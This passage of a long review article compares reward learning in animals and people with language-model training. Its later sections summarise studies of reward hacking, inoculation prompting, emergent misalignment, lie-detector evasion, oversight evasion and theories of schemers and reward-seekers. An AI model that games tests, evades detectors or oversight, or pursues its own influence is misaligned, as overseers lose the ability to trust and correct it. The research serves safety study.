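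In one group, the trials stayed 60 seconds apart but only half of the tones led to sugar water, so rewards came about 120 seconds apart. The mice that learned needed 45 rewards, about half as many as when every tone was rewarded. Each reward taught them more, but they ended up licking less than half as often, and two of the ten did not learn by this measure.

The findings concern a simple association between a cue and an outcome. Burke and colleagues suggest that skills may still need many repetitions because the learner has to distinguish fine details or control precise movements.

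### What does dopamine signal?

The spacing results are part of a dispute about dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain neurons release in response to rewards and the cues that predict them. In the dominant theory, dopamine carries a temporal-difference error, which extends the Rescorla–Wagner error to events spread over time:

error = reward now + γ × new prediction of later reward − old prediction

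Here γ discounts later rewards. A critic in reinforcement learning uses the same quantity to credit the steps of an attempt.

Jeong and colleagues proposed that learning runs backwards instead. In their model, ANCCR, a reward prompts the animal to update how often a cue has preceded it, and dopamine signals whether an event is worth finding a cause for. The model then works out how often the reward follows the cue with Bayes' rule:

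P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The spacing rule follows if the animal must also estimate the terms on the right over the same stretch of past experience. The model updates P(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives, so if rewards become ten times rarer, it makes a tenth as many updates. Each update must then be ten times as large to cover the same period.

Burke and colleagues compared three models with their data, and only ANCCR reproduced the proportional rule. A temporal-difference model fitted much better once they multiplied its learning rate by the time between rewards, but the evidence still favoured ANCCR by about 15 to 1. They point out that nothing in temporal-difference theory justifies this change. However, the comparison comes from the laboratory that developed ANCCR.

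Jeong and colleagues tested the two theories in eleven ways. In one test, mice with no previous training received drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse, whereas a prediction error signal should have shrunk a little as the mice came to expect drops in that place. In another test, the researchers stopped giving a reward after a familiar cue. The mice stopped licking, but their dopamine response to the cue remained well above zero.

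Qian and colleagues found contrary evidence. Their mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. The researchers then added extra water on other trials, either without warning or after a different odour. The mice's licking and dopamine responses to odour A fell only when the extra water came without warning. Odour A preceded half of all rewards in both cases, so a simple backward-looking measure can't explain the difference.

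A temporal-difference model can explain this result, but only if it represents the time between trials suitably. One simpler version predicted no change in either case, and another predicted a fall in both. The published version, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that mice may treat two odours that both lead to water as partly the same cue, which would protect the response to odour A under ANCCR too.

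The dispute continues. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports on an experiment that replaced natural rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine axons in mice. The results favour the prediction-error theory. Both theories explain why equal rewards can teach different amounts, so the dispute is mainly about how animals calculate those amounts.

### How people divide credit

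Experiments can measure which of several possible causes people credit for a reward. In *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall had 28 people invest up to $10 at a time with four partners or, in a matched task, with four slot machines. Each partner had their own pattern of returns, and the four machines had the same four patterns.

The researchers fitted a learning model with a measure of credit precision. At a precision of 1, a return changes a person's opinion only of the partner or machine that produced it, while at 0 it changes their opinion of all four equally. The average was 0.74 for partners and 0.54 for machines. People also assigned gains more precisely than losses, so a bad result with one machine tended to lower investments in the others. They invested an average of $7.12 with the best partner and $6.43 in the equally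 generous machine.

A reviewer objected that the partners were shown as faces while the machines differed only in colour, so the result might reflect how distinctive the pictures were. Lamba and colleagues replied that an earlier study of 354 people had used equally simple pictures for both and still found faster learning about partners. This weakens the objection, but the earlier study measured how quickly people adapted, not how precisely they assigned credit, so the pictures may still account for some of the difference.

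People can also use what they know about causes to decide which rewards count. In *Human subjects exploit a cognitive map for credit assignment* (Moran, Dayan and Dolan, 2021), 42 participants repeatedly chose between two of four farmers. Each farmer grew two vegetables, and participants had memorised which ones. After each choice, they saw whether each of the four vegetables had sold but earned money only for the two the chosen farmer grew.

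A simple learner would credit the chosen farmer with every sale, but participants gave the farmer credit of 0.61 for a vegetable the farmer grew and −0.15 for one the farmer didn't grow. The same good result could raise or lower the value of a choice. The negative credit may work like a baseline, since a good result elsewhere makes one's own choice look worse. Participants also learned more about a vegetable's own value when it had distinguished the two farmers on offer (credit of 0.28) than when it hadn't (0.15). The task was hard, and participants picked the better farmer only 55.5% of the time, compared with 82% for an ideal learner.

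*Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment* (Moran, Dayan and Dolan, 2021) describes a related study with 40 people, in which one of the two results of a choice was hidden behind a curtain. Participants could work out what it was from the other result. When they could do so only afterwards, the visible result lost credit and the hidden one did not, even though identifying the hidden one took effort. The evidence was fairly weak, with p-values for the main comparisons only just below the usual 5% threshold, so the finding needs to be replicated.

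Recognising a success takes effort that could otherwise go into learning. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. A correct answer produced either "+1" or an abstract image that the participant had just seen labelled as the goal. The two kinds of feedback were equally informative, but the 54 participants in the first experiment learned less well from goal images than from "+1", and their learning from goal images got worse as the number of different goals rose from one to four.

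In Molinaro and Collins's second experiment, 51 people learned better when all goal images shared one feature, such as a colour, than when they had to remember combinations of features. Participants also recognised the simpler goals more reliably, but this did not predict who learned more from them. The researchers suggest that a simple rule for what counts as success frees working memory for learning.

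### Rescaling rewards to the range on offer

People also judge a reward by the other rewards available. Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri studied this in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2021) by having people choose between pairs of options. A success was worth 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The better option in each pair succeeded 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, so the two options were worth an average of 7.5 and 2.5 points in the 10-point pairs, and 0.75 and 0.25 points in the 1-point pairs.

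Later, the researchers offered new combinations of the same options. Many participants preferred the option worth 0.75 points to the one worth 2.5. They had apparently learned how good each option was within its original pair and forgotten the difference in scale. The following formula describes this kind of rescaling:

rescaled reward = (reward − lowest available) / (highest available − lowest available)

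When people rescale rewards to fit their context, a success counts as 1 whether it brings 10 points or 1 point. This helps them learn small differences as well as large ones, but it misleads them when they compare options from different contexts. Bavard and colleagues also found that the rescaling was stronger in easier versions of the task, so better learning at first could lead to worse choices later.

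GRPO also rescales rewards by context, but its results can differ from those of the human formula. With rewards of 1 and 0, the human formula gives every success a value of 1, while GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when successes are rarer in its group.

### How close is the match with network training?

Animals differ from trained networks in ways that limit any comparison. A reward's value to an animal depends on the animal's condition, such as hunger or thirst, and can change after training. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so the rats came to dislike them. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less, although pressing had never made them ill. If a developer decides that a result is now worth nothing, a trained network's behaviour stays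 the same until further training changes it.

Animals also keep acting and learning between rewards, so a period without reward can give them information, as it did for the mice. But a network's parameters don't change during a ten-minute wait between two updates.

People also form explicit beliefs about causes, which can change what they learn from the same events. Jan De Houwer, Tom Beckers and Steven Glautier found that people showed more blocking when they believed that the outcome could have been stronger than it was. This makes sense because if an effect is already at its maximum, adding a second cause can't make it stronger, so the result is weak evidence about whether that cause works. A language model can also reason about causes during an attempt, but an ordinary policy-gradient update does not use that reasoning to divide the credit.

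The comparison below counts a mechanism as shared only if essentially the same calculation produces both effects.

| Effect in animals or people | Nearest counterpart in network training | Shared mechanism or similar result? |
|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing | Gradient starvation between features of unequal strength | Shared in linear models: both cues learn from one error, which the stronger uses up faster |
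| Blocking | A feature that appears after the network already predicts the answer | Shared: little error remains |
| More learning about reliable cues | Faster growth of features that the network already uses | Similar result: no separate attention process is needed in the network |
| More learning about uncertain cues | Larger total updates on prompts with mixed results | Similar result: GRPO compares answers in one group, not a cue's past surprises |
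| Preparedness and drift towards natural habits | Features and habits from pretraining | Similar result: evolution and earlier training both give the learner a bias |
| Weaker learning after a delay | Discounting and eligibility traces | Possibly shared with those methods, but absent when every token gets the same credit |
| Habits under chance rewards | More of a common behaviour under random rewards | Similar result: clipping may cause it in networks |
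| More learning from widely spaced rewards | A larger advantage for a rare success in a group | Similar result: GRPO responds to rarity, not to elapsed time |
| Rescaling to the available range | GRPO's normalisation within a group | Partly shared: both use relative rewards, but with different formulas |
| Spreading credit to the wrong cause | One advantage for every token in an answer | Similar result: people confuse possible causes, while the algorithm does not try to separate them |

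## Why can equally good training examples generalise in different directions?

When training gives one score to a whole answer, it strengthens the reasoning in that answer along with the result. Two equally correct programs can therefore teach a model different habits if the reasoning behind them differs. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) provides the clearest case. A model trained only on honest solutions to coding problems then cheated more often on new problems of the same kind.

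### Honest code written under a prompt that encouraged cheating

The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one test gave 20 as the smallest of the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. (Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers wanted.)

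The researchers first wrote a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the user's request. In it, they told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing wrong ones, and said it would otherwise get no reward. Under this prompt, 28% of the model's solutions were hacks. The researchers then drew ten solutions per problem and kept one that was not a hack. Finally, they deleted the system prompt and trained the model to give these solutions in response to the problem alone.

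In the control condition, the model trained with the system prompt left in. The researchers tested both versions on held-out problems from the same set. Although every training example for both versions ended in an honest program, the control version hacked less than the original model, while the version trained without the system prompt hacked significantly more.

The examples also contained the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one of the tests was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then wrote a correct program. Such cases were a minority. In a random sample of ten examples, the researchers found two as suspicious as their worst examples, one borderline and seven innocent.

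Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest solutions without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. A reader objected that this comparison is misleading, because "ordinary training" kept the prompt that asked for hacks. A model trained that way can learn to hack only when told to.

### How honest examples can increase cheating

If a token appears in a share q of the examples at some point in the text, and the model gives it a probability of p there under the training prompt, the average push that imitation gives its logit is

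q × (1 − p) − (1 − q) × p = q − p

Suppose half of the honest solutions start with a plan to pass the tests. With the system prompt left in, the model already makes such a plan about half the time, so the average push towards making one is close to zero. Without the system prompt, the model might make such a plan only 10% of the time, so the push is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Training also pushes against hacking, because none of the examples ends in a hack. The net effect depends on the relative strength of these two pushes.

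For a rough illustration, suppose that a model hacks in 60% of the attempts in which it plans to pass the tests and in 5% of the others, and that training halves both rates. Training without the system prompt also brings the share of attempts with such a plan to 50%. The overall rates of hacking, on problems without the system prompt, are then:

| How often the model plans to pass the tests at first | Before training | After training with the system prompt | After training without it |
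|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 27.0% | 13.5% | 16.3% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what happened when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both hacked often before this training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

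The calculation also suggests that the increase may be temporary. If training continued until the model never hacked after making such a plan, the plans would do no harm. One reader of the post expected the same, but testing this would take a longer training run.

### Stated intentions or statistical traces?

The honest solutions could have taught hacking in two ways. Their reasoning openly discusses how to pass the tests, and a model trained to imitate it reasons that way more often. The solutions might also contain statistical traces of the system prompt, such as small shifts in word choice that mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers call the transfer of a trait through such traces subliminal learning.

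Training a different model on the same solutions helps to separate these explanations. A stated intention can affect any model, but a statistical trace should mainly affect the model that produced it, because another model is unlikely to connect the same small shifts with the same trait. In the other models, training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions also led to more hacking than training with the system prompt did, so traces can't explain the whole effect. They may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini itself, where the effect was strongest.

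Another reader suggested that the filter was part of the cause. Honest solutions are more likely to pass the filter if the problem is hard to hack. On such a problem, talking about the tests may be as close to hacking as the model can get, so a set full of such examples would still favour hacking. Keeping one honest solution out of ten for each problem weakens this objection, because it keeps many of the problems that the model often hacks. The objection still applies to problems where all ten solutions were hacks, since none of these problems stayed in the set.

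The same reader was 80% confident that the effect on other models would at least halve if the researchers removed every solution that stated an intention to pass the tests. The researchers similarly expected that halving the number of solutions that mention the tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. A more direct test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still increased, the programs themselves would have to be the cause.

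A third objection was that the training examples might have included hacks, since a language model had judged them. A researcher read many of the 146 examples and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge because the model picked one of two programs. However, the results come from variants of a single coding task, and the models were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

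### Reversing the mismatch

If a model cheats more after writing its examples under a prompt that encourages cheating and training on them under a neutral one, the opposite mismatch should make it cheat less. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) tests this with recontextualisation, in which a model generates answers under one prompt and trains on them as if they had answered another. To reduce cheating, the training prompt has to be more permissive of cheating than the generating prompt. For instance, the model might answer after an instruction to be honest, then train on that answer as if it had been told to lie.

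The formula above shows why this could help. Suppose 10% of the answers are lies when the prompt asks for honesty and 60% are lies when it asks for lies. Training the model under the lying prompt to imitate answers given under the honest prompt then gives lying an average push of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. A reward that mistakenly favours some lies has to overcome this push before lying can increase.

In one experiment, the researchers used GRPO to train the open model Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model based on a lie detector. The reward model learned to score undetected lies above true answers, and true answers above detected lies. The detector caught 70% of lies, so the model could get a higher reward by learning to evade it. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points. When the model generated its answers under an honesty instruction and was trained on them with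 the instruction removed, the rate fell by 1.7 points.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a detector that caught 95% of lies. Ordinary training now reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualisation reduced it to 6.0%. The true reward, which gives no credit for deceptive answers, was also higher after ordinary training (1.90 compared with 1.71). Recontextualisation can therefore make results slightly worse if the training reward is already accurate.

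In a coding experiment closer to the one with the honest solutions, GPT-4.1-mini had to write programs for problems with three tests, the first of which was always wrong. Training favoured programs that passed the most tests. After ordinary training, up to about a third of the programs were hacks. The best results came from asking for general solutions when the model generated programs, and for passing the tests at any cost during training. With this combination, about 11% of the programs were hacks and more than 53% were correct.

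In another experiment, a judge rewarded answers for meeting superficial criteria, such as containing certain keywords. When generation and training used the same prompt, the model learned to game the criteria whether that prompt encouraged gaming, discouraged it or didn't mention it. Telling a model to behave well therefore isn't enough if the reward still favours bad behaviour and the update uses the same instruction. Training prompts that were irrelevant or that discouraged gaming didn't help either.

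The prompts' meaning may not explain all of the improvement in the lie-detector experiment, because even random training instructions can help when training with GRPO. If changing the prompt is enough to move many tokens beyond GRPO's clipping limits, the update ignores those tokens and the policy changes less.

Recontextualisation also made models slightly worse at following instructions in some tests, perhaps because they had seen many examples in which the answer did not do what the prompt asked. It was also harder to deliberately make them misbehave, which is usually good but could be a problem when a developer wants to test an environment for loopholes. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues suspect that the method may become less effective in long training runs, although they have not seen this happen.

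### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Sometimes a developer has flawed training examples and can't generate better ones. In that case, they can use inoculation prompting, which keeps the answers but rewrites the prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour. After training, the developer uses the model without that request.

Two groups developed the method at the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training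 answers were the same in each case, so the added sentence determined which habit spread.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed examples. In one set, every program passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. After training on it, the open model Qwen-2-7B hacked less if the training prompts had asked for code that works only on that test. With two of the four instructions that asked for this, it even wrote correct programs more often than the original model, presumably because the examples also taught it to follow instructions and write valid Python.

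The method also worked when the training data contained a misleading cue, like those that some image classifiers and game-playing agents rely on. In a training set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating and every other review had a low one. The researchers tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Stating the original pattern in the training prompts prevented most of the loss in accuracy, while stating a pattern about food or shoe size helped much less.

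### Does a good explanation leave less to learn?

Both groups propose that an inoculation prompt works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If all the examples show a behaviour that the model would produce 2% of the time, the average push towards it is 0.98. If the prompt raises the probability to 70%, the push is only 0.30, so training puts less pressure on the model's general disposition to change.

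If this explanation is right, the prompts that most strongly elicit the behaviour before training should work best as inoculation prompts. Wichers and colleagues found that how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour correlated with how well it inoculated. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for hacking in the model Mixtral and for flattery, in which a model agreed with users' wrong answers to mathematics problems.

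Some of their results don't fit this pattern. Three instructions strongly elicited flattery but did little to prevent the model from learning it. An instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than the same instruction with the word "respond". Conversely, an example of a hack in the prompt did not make Mixtral hack but worked well as an inoculation. None of the inoculation prompts made the original Qwen-2-7B hack either, but all of them reduced the hacking it learned from the hard-coded programs.

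In the Qwen case, then, the behaviour can't have been less surprising at the start. Perhaps the model learned just as much with the instruction, but learned to connect the hacks with it, so that much of the change depended on the instruction. The instruction's meaning would still matter, because a model can connect a behaviour more easily with a description of it than with an unrelated sentence.

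Tan and colleagues tested the role of earlier associations by creating new ones. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to use capitals when its prompt said "You are Alice" and to write in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. As an inoculation prompt, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked much less well than an explicit request for capitals. A prompt can therefore inoculate through an association the model has only just learned, though such an association doesn't guarantee a strong effect.

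### The same insecure code, requested for a class

The content of the prompt can also determine whether training changes a model's behaviour far outside the trained task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

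Betley and colleagues used two control sets. In one, the requests were the same but the code was secure. In the other, the code was just as insecure, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on either control set did not become broadly misaligned in the usual tests, so the insecure code alone does not determine what a model learns. They suggest that handing over insecure code without warning implies bad intentions, while supplying it for a class doesn't.

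Tan and colleagues tested this idea with inoculation. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts for the insecure code, and the model gave far fewer misaligned answers when they later left the sentence out. A more specific description saying that the code often contains subtle errors also worked, but an almost identical one that didn't mention errors did not. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, so the prompt had mostly prevented the broad change but not the narrow one.

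The sentence about malice also worked on harmless example answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as naming solos on an out-of-tune recorder as favourite music. Training on these answers caused some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the unusual answers as a sign of bad intent. The sentence's success supports this, but they didn't measure the supposed intent directly.

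The best evidence from reinforcement learning comes from the AI company Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in the company's own training environments. Hacks earned the same reward, but a model told in its training prompt that hacking was acceptable in the task was less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

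This is compatible with the finding that using the same prompt for generation and training increases the gaming of superficial criteria. That experiment measured the rewarded behaviour itself, whereas Anthropic's result is about how far other kinds of misbehaviour spread. An inoculated model may well hack more in the task it was trained on and still behave better elsewhere.

### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

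Explanations based on stated intentions and statistical traces cover what the examples convey, but not why a model would change its general behaviour when a change confined to the training task would fit the examples just as well. Tan and colleagues mention a proposal by Turner and colleagues that a broad change is a more stable solution than a narrow one.

A model with two adjustable weights shows how a broad change in behaviour can also require a smaller change to the weights. One weight represents a general disposition towards bad behaviour and applies in every context, while the other applies only in the context of the training examples. In that context, the log-odds of bad behaviour are a starting value plus both weights.

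Suppose bad behaviour starts with a probability of 2% in every context, and training raises it to 90% in the training context. The log-odds there have to rise by 6.1. Both weights receive the same gradient, so each rises by about 3. Only the general weight counts in other contexts, where its rise increases the probability of bad behaviour from 2% to 30%.

A narrow solution would leave the general weight at zero and raise the specific one by 6.1, which would make the sum of the squared changes twice as large as when the weights share the change. Gradient descent splits the change between the weights because that is the shortest way to fit the examples, so the part added to the general weight affects every context.

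If an inoculation prompt already raises the probability of bad behaviour to 70% in the training context, the model has much less to learn. The log-odds have to rise by only 1.35, and half of that increase goes to the general weight. In other contexts, the probability therefore rises from 2% to about 4% instead of to 30%.

Adding examples of good behaviour in other contexts pushes the general weight back down, so the specific weight has to rise further to fit the bad examples. With enough good examples, the model behaves well in ordinary situations but badly in situations that resemble the bad examples. Real networks have far more than two weights and no clear border between contexts, but experiments have found the same pattern.

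### When the misbehaviour depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for this pattern in models that seemed not to have developed emergent misalignment. They asked the usual test questions, such as how to make money quickly, first on their own and then with a cue from the training examples. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text. For models trained on code for teaching, it was a sentence about preparing a class.

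| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | About 0.1% or less | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 0.3% |

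Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the classroom cue, so the cue alone did not cause the misalignment. The control with code for teaching is therefore weaker evidence for GPT-4.1 than it first appeared, though it remains good evidence for GPT-4o. Training on harmless chats after the insecure code, rather than mixing the two, left only a small effect.

The cue doesn't have to involve the same task. In another experiment, the training set consisted mainly of ordinary recipes, but 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

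Inoculated models have the same weakness. After training on insecure code with the sentence about a malicious assistant, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that a prompt that only mentioned the kind of code the model writes could bring back the misalignment.

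An inoculation prompt can make the behaviour more common when the prompt is present. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on examples whose answers fitted Hitler's biography whenever a question asked for a particular format. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. After inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", in nine of ten runs it almost never did so under normal prompts. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" led to rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the run.

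A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might have, worked much better. The behaviour disappeared in every run and returned only under prompts very similar to the original. How well one inoculation prompt works is therefore a poor guide to how well another will.

### Examples that the model would have written itself

If surprise drives the broad change, training a model on its own answers should do less harm than training it on another model's. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write wrong answers to the same 6,000 trivia questions, under an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. They then trained GPT-4.1 on each set, with the prompt left in.

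When the test questions came with the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on its own answers caused no misalignment under a similar prompt that asked for obvious answers, or under one that asked for right answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

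For DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, the researchers also prepared five sets of answers that ranged from typical to untypical of the model. The less probable the answers were under the model, the more misalignment the cues produced after training. This result is some of the most direct evidence for the role of surprise, because the task stayed the same while the probability of the answers changed. It doesn't rule out every other explanation, because the answers may have differed in other ways.

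Including the model's reasoning in the training examples also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. This seems to conflict with the experiment on honest solutions, in which reasoning was the most likely cause of the increase in hacking. The difference may be whether the prompt explains the reasoning. In the trivia experiment, the prompt asked for wrong answers, so a model that reasoned about how to give one was following instructions. In the experiment on honest solutions, Azarbal and colleagues had removed the instruction that explained the reasoning about tests, and a model trained to imitate that reasoning learned to think about passing tests without being told to.

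### How far hacking spreads in different models

The effects of the same kind of training can also spread further in one model than in another. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on hacks that caused only minor harm raised their rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where a hack would cause serious harm. After training only on tasks without oversight, the rate of hacks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The effects spread further in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were all artificial and similarly structured, so some of the increase may reflect a habit tied to that structure rather than a greater willingness to cause harm.

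EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found large differences between model families. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and trained models to exploit some of these kinds. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models then became significantly better at exploiting the other kinds, but Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. Qwen models were also very slow to learn to hack in reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. The training seems to have improved a skill that Qwen models used on request, while in GPT-OSS it also made hacking more common without a request.

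## Which motivations does training favour when several would earn the same reward?

The difference between the GPT-OSS and Qwen models suggests that reward alone does not determine what a model comes to aim at. If the coding model passes the leap-year tests, it may have been trying to write a correct program, to pass the tests, or to produce whatever it expected the grader to score highly. It may also have followed a habit from similar tasks, with no wider aim. The checker examines only the program, so the reward is 1 in every case. These motives would lead to different programs if one of the tests were wrong.

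### Turner's argument about reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a capable agent trained with rewards need not try to get reward, although researchers have often assumed that it will. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

The argument starts from the premise that an update strengthens computations that favour the rewarded action, and these need not involve reward. In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button that triggers an update whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment recognise rubbish and control the robot's movements, so the update strengthens those. The robot may later work out what the button does, but nothing in its training has tied its actions to the button, so the robot has no motive to press it.

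Turner concludes that an agent doesn't come to want reward merely because it was trained with reward. Turner also concludes that a reward's function is to set the direction and size of an update, not to express how good an outcome is. In reward shaping, for example, designers may reward a sound outline to speed up learning even if they place no value on outlines.

In November 2022 he corrected the essay's claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, noting that this isn't true in general. A gradient depends on what would make the action more probable, even if that played no part in causing the action. In the earlier example with a large and a small feature, both weights start at zero and have no influence, but the first update strengthens both. A computation about reward could gain influence in the same way if it was active and favoured the same action.

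In September 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly instead of planning with a model of the world. Other methods can pursue reward by design. Value iteration, for example, calculates the value of each situation from all the rewards that could follow it, so it would eventually send the agent to a drug on the other side of the world if that drug carried an enormous reward. A policy-gradient method would give no update towards the drug if the policy never tried it.

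### Three objections

The restriction applies to the training algorithm, but a policy trained this way can still learn to plan. It might learn an internal procedure that predicts what the grader wants and chooses actions accordingly. Turner accepts that this could happen if the agent already acts on thoughts about reward, because training would then strengthen those thoughts. In 2022 he saw no more reason to expect such thoughts early in training than thoughts about the colour of the walls. That answer is weak for language models, which have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

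Turner disputes another objection, that training should produce agents that seek reward because it keeps whatever earns a high reward. Turner's analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making this their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns a reward only at a goal that is also the only red object, training selects equally for reaching red objects.

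This reply shows that selection does not single out reward-seekers, but it works only while reward always coincides with the other things a model might aim at, such as correct programs. If 2% of the tests are wrong, a model that aims at correct programs loses reward on them that a model aiming at a high score still earns, so selection slightly favours the second model.

The objection with the most experimental support is that models do game their tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Telling models not to exploit particular features of the environment reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

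Turner replies that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into its program. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal itself, such as by overwriting the function that calculates the reward. Almost all observed hacking is specification gaming, while his essay was about reward optimisation. When Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward function, Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

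A model's written reasoning isn't enough to determine its motive. A model that writes "To get a higher reward, I should do X" might want reward for its own sake, but it might also want reward as a means to another end, be talking loosely about doing well, or be imitating how people write about AI. Turner proposes a choice test that could provide evidence against his view. Across varied tasks, the model would have to choose a higher reward over completing the task in more than 70% of cases where it couldn't have both. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, and the behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples of reward-seeking. Repeating the result in a model that had read nothing about AI would help to rule out imitation.

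### The behavioural selection model

Turner's argument concerns how an update works inside the network. The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, instead predicts which motives would survive training. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation that influences the AI's actions. Training can give a pattern more or less influence, depending on the consequences of the actions it causes. For example, a pattern can gain influence by causing actions that earn a high reward. The patterns that most increase their own influence in this way are the most likely to control the AI's behaviour in deployment, when people use it.

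This is a theoretical framework and not an experimental result. It predicts that selection cannot separate motives that cause the same behaviour in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, describes three families of motives that could all perform about as well as possible:

- **Fitness-seekers** aim at being selected, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
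- **Schemers** have a long-term goal, and aim at being selected because influence in deployment would help them reach it.
- **Kludges** are mixtures of narrower drives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. One drive might make the tests pass in coding tasks while another pleases the user in conversation.

An intended motivation can compete with these other motivations only if acting on it also earns close to the maximum reward. Inoculation prompting can help by making the rewarded behaviour compatible with following instructions.

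Fitness-seekers can also differ in what they seek. One might seek a high reward for the whole attempt, while another seeks only the rewards that follow its current action. These aims are the same when there is a single reward at the end, but they can conflict when each step has its own reward. A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to remain in use and would give up reward to do so.

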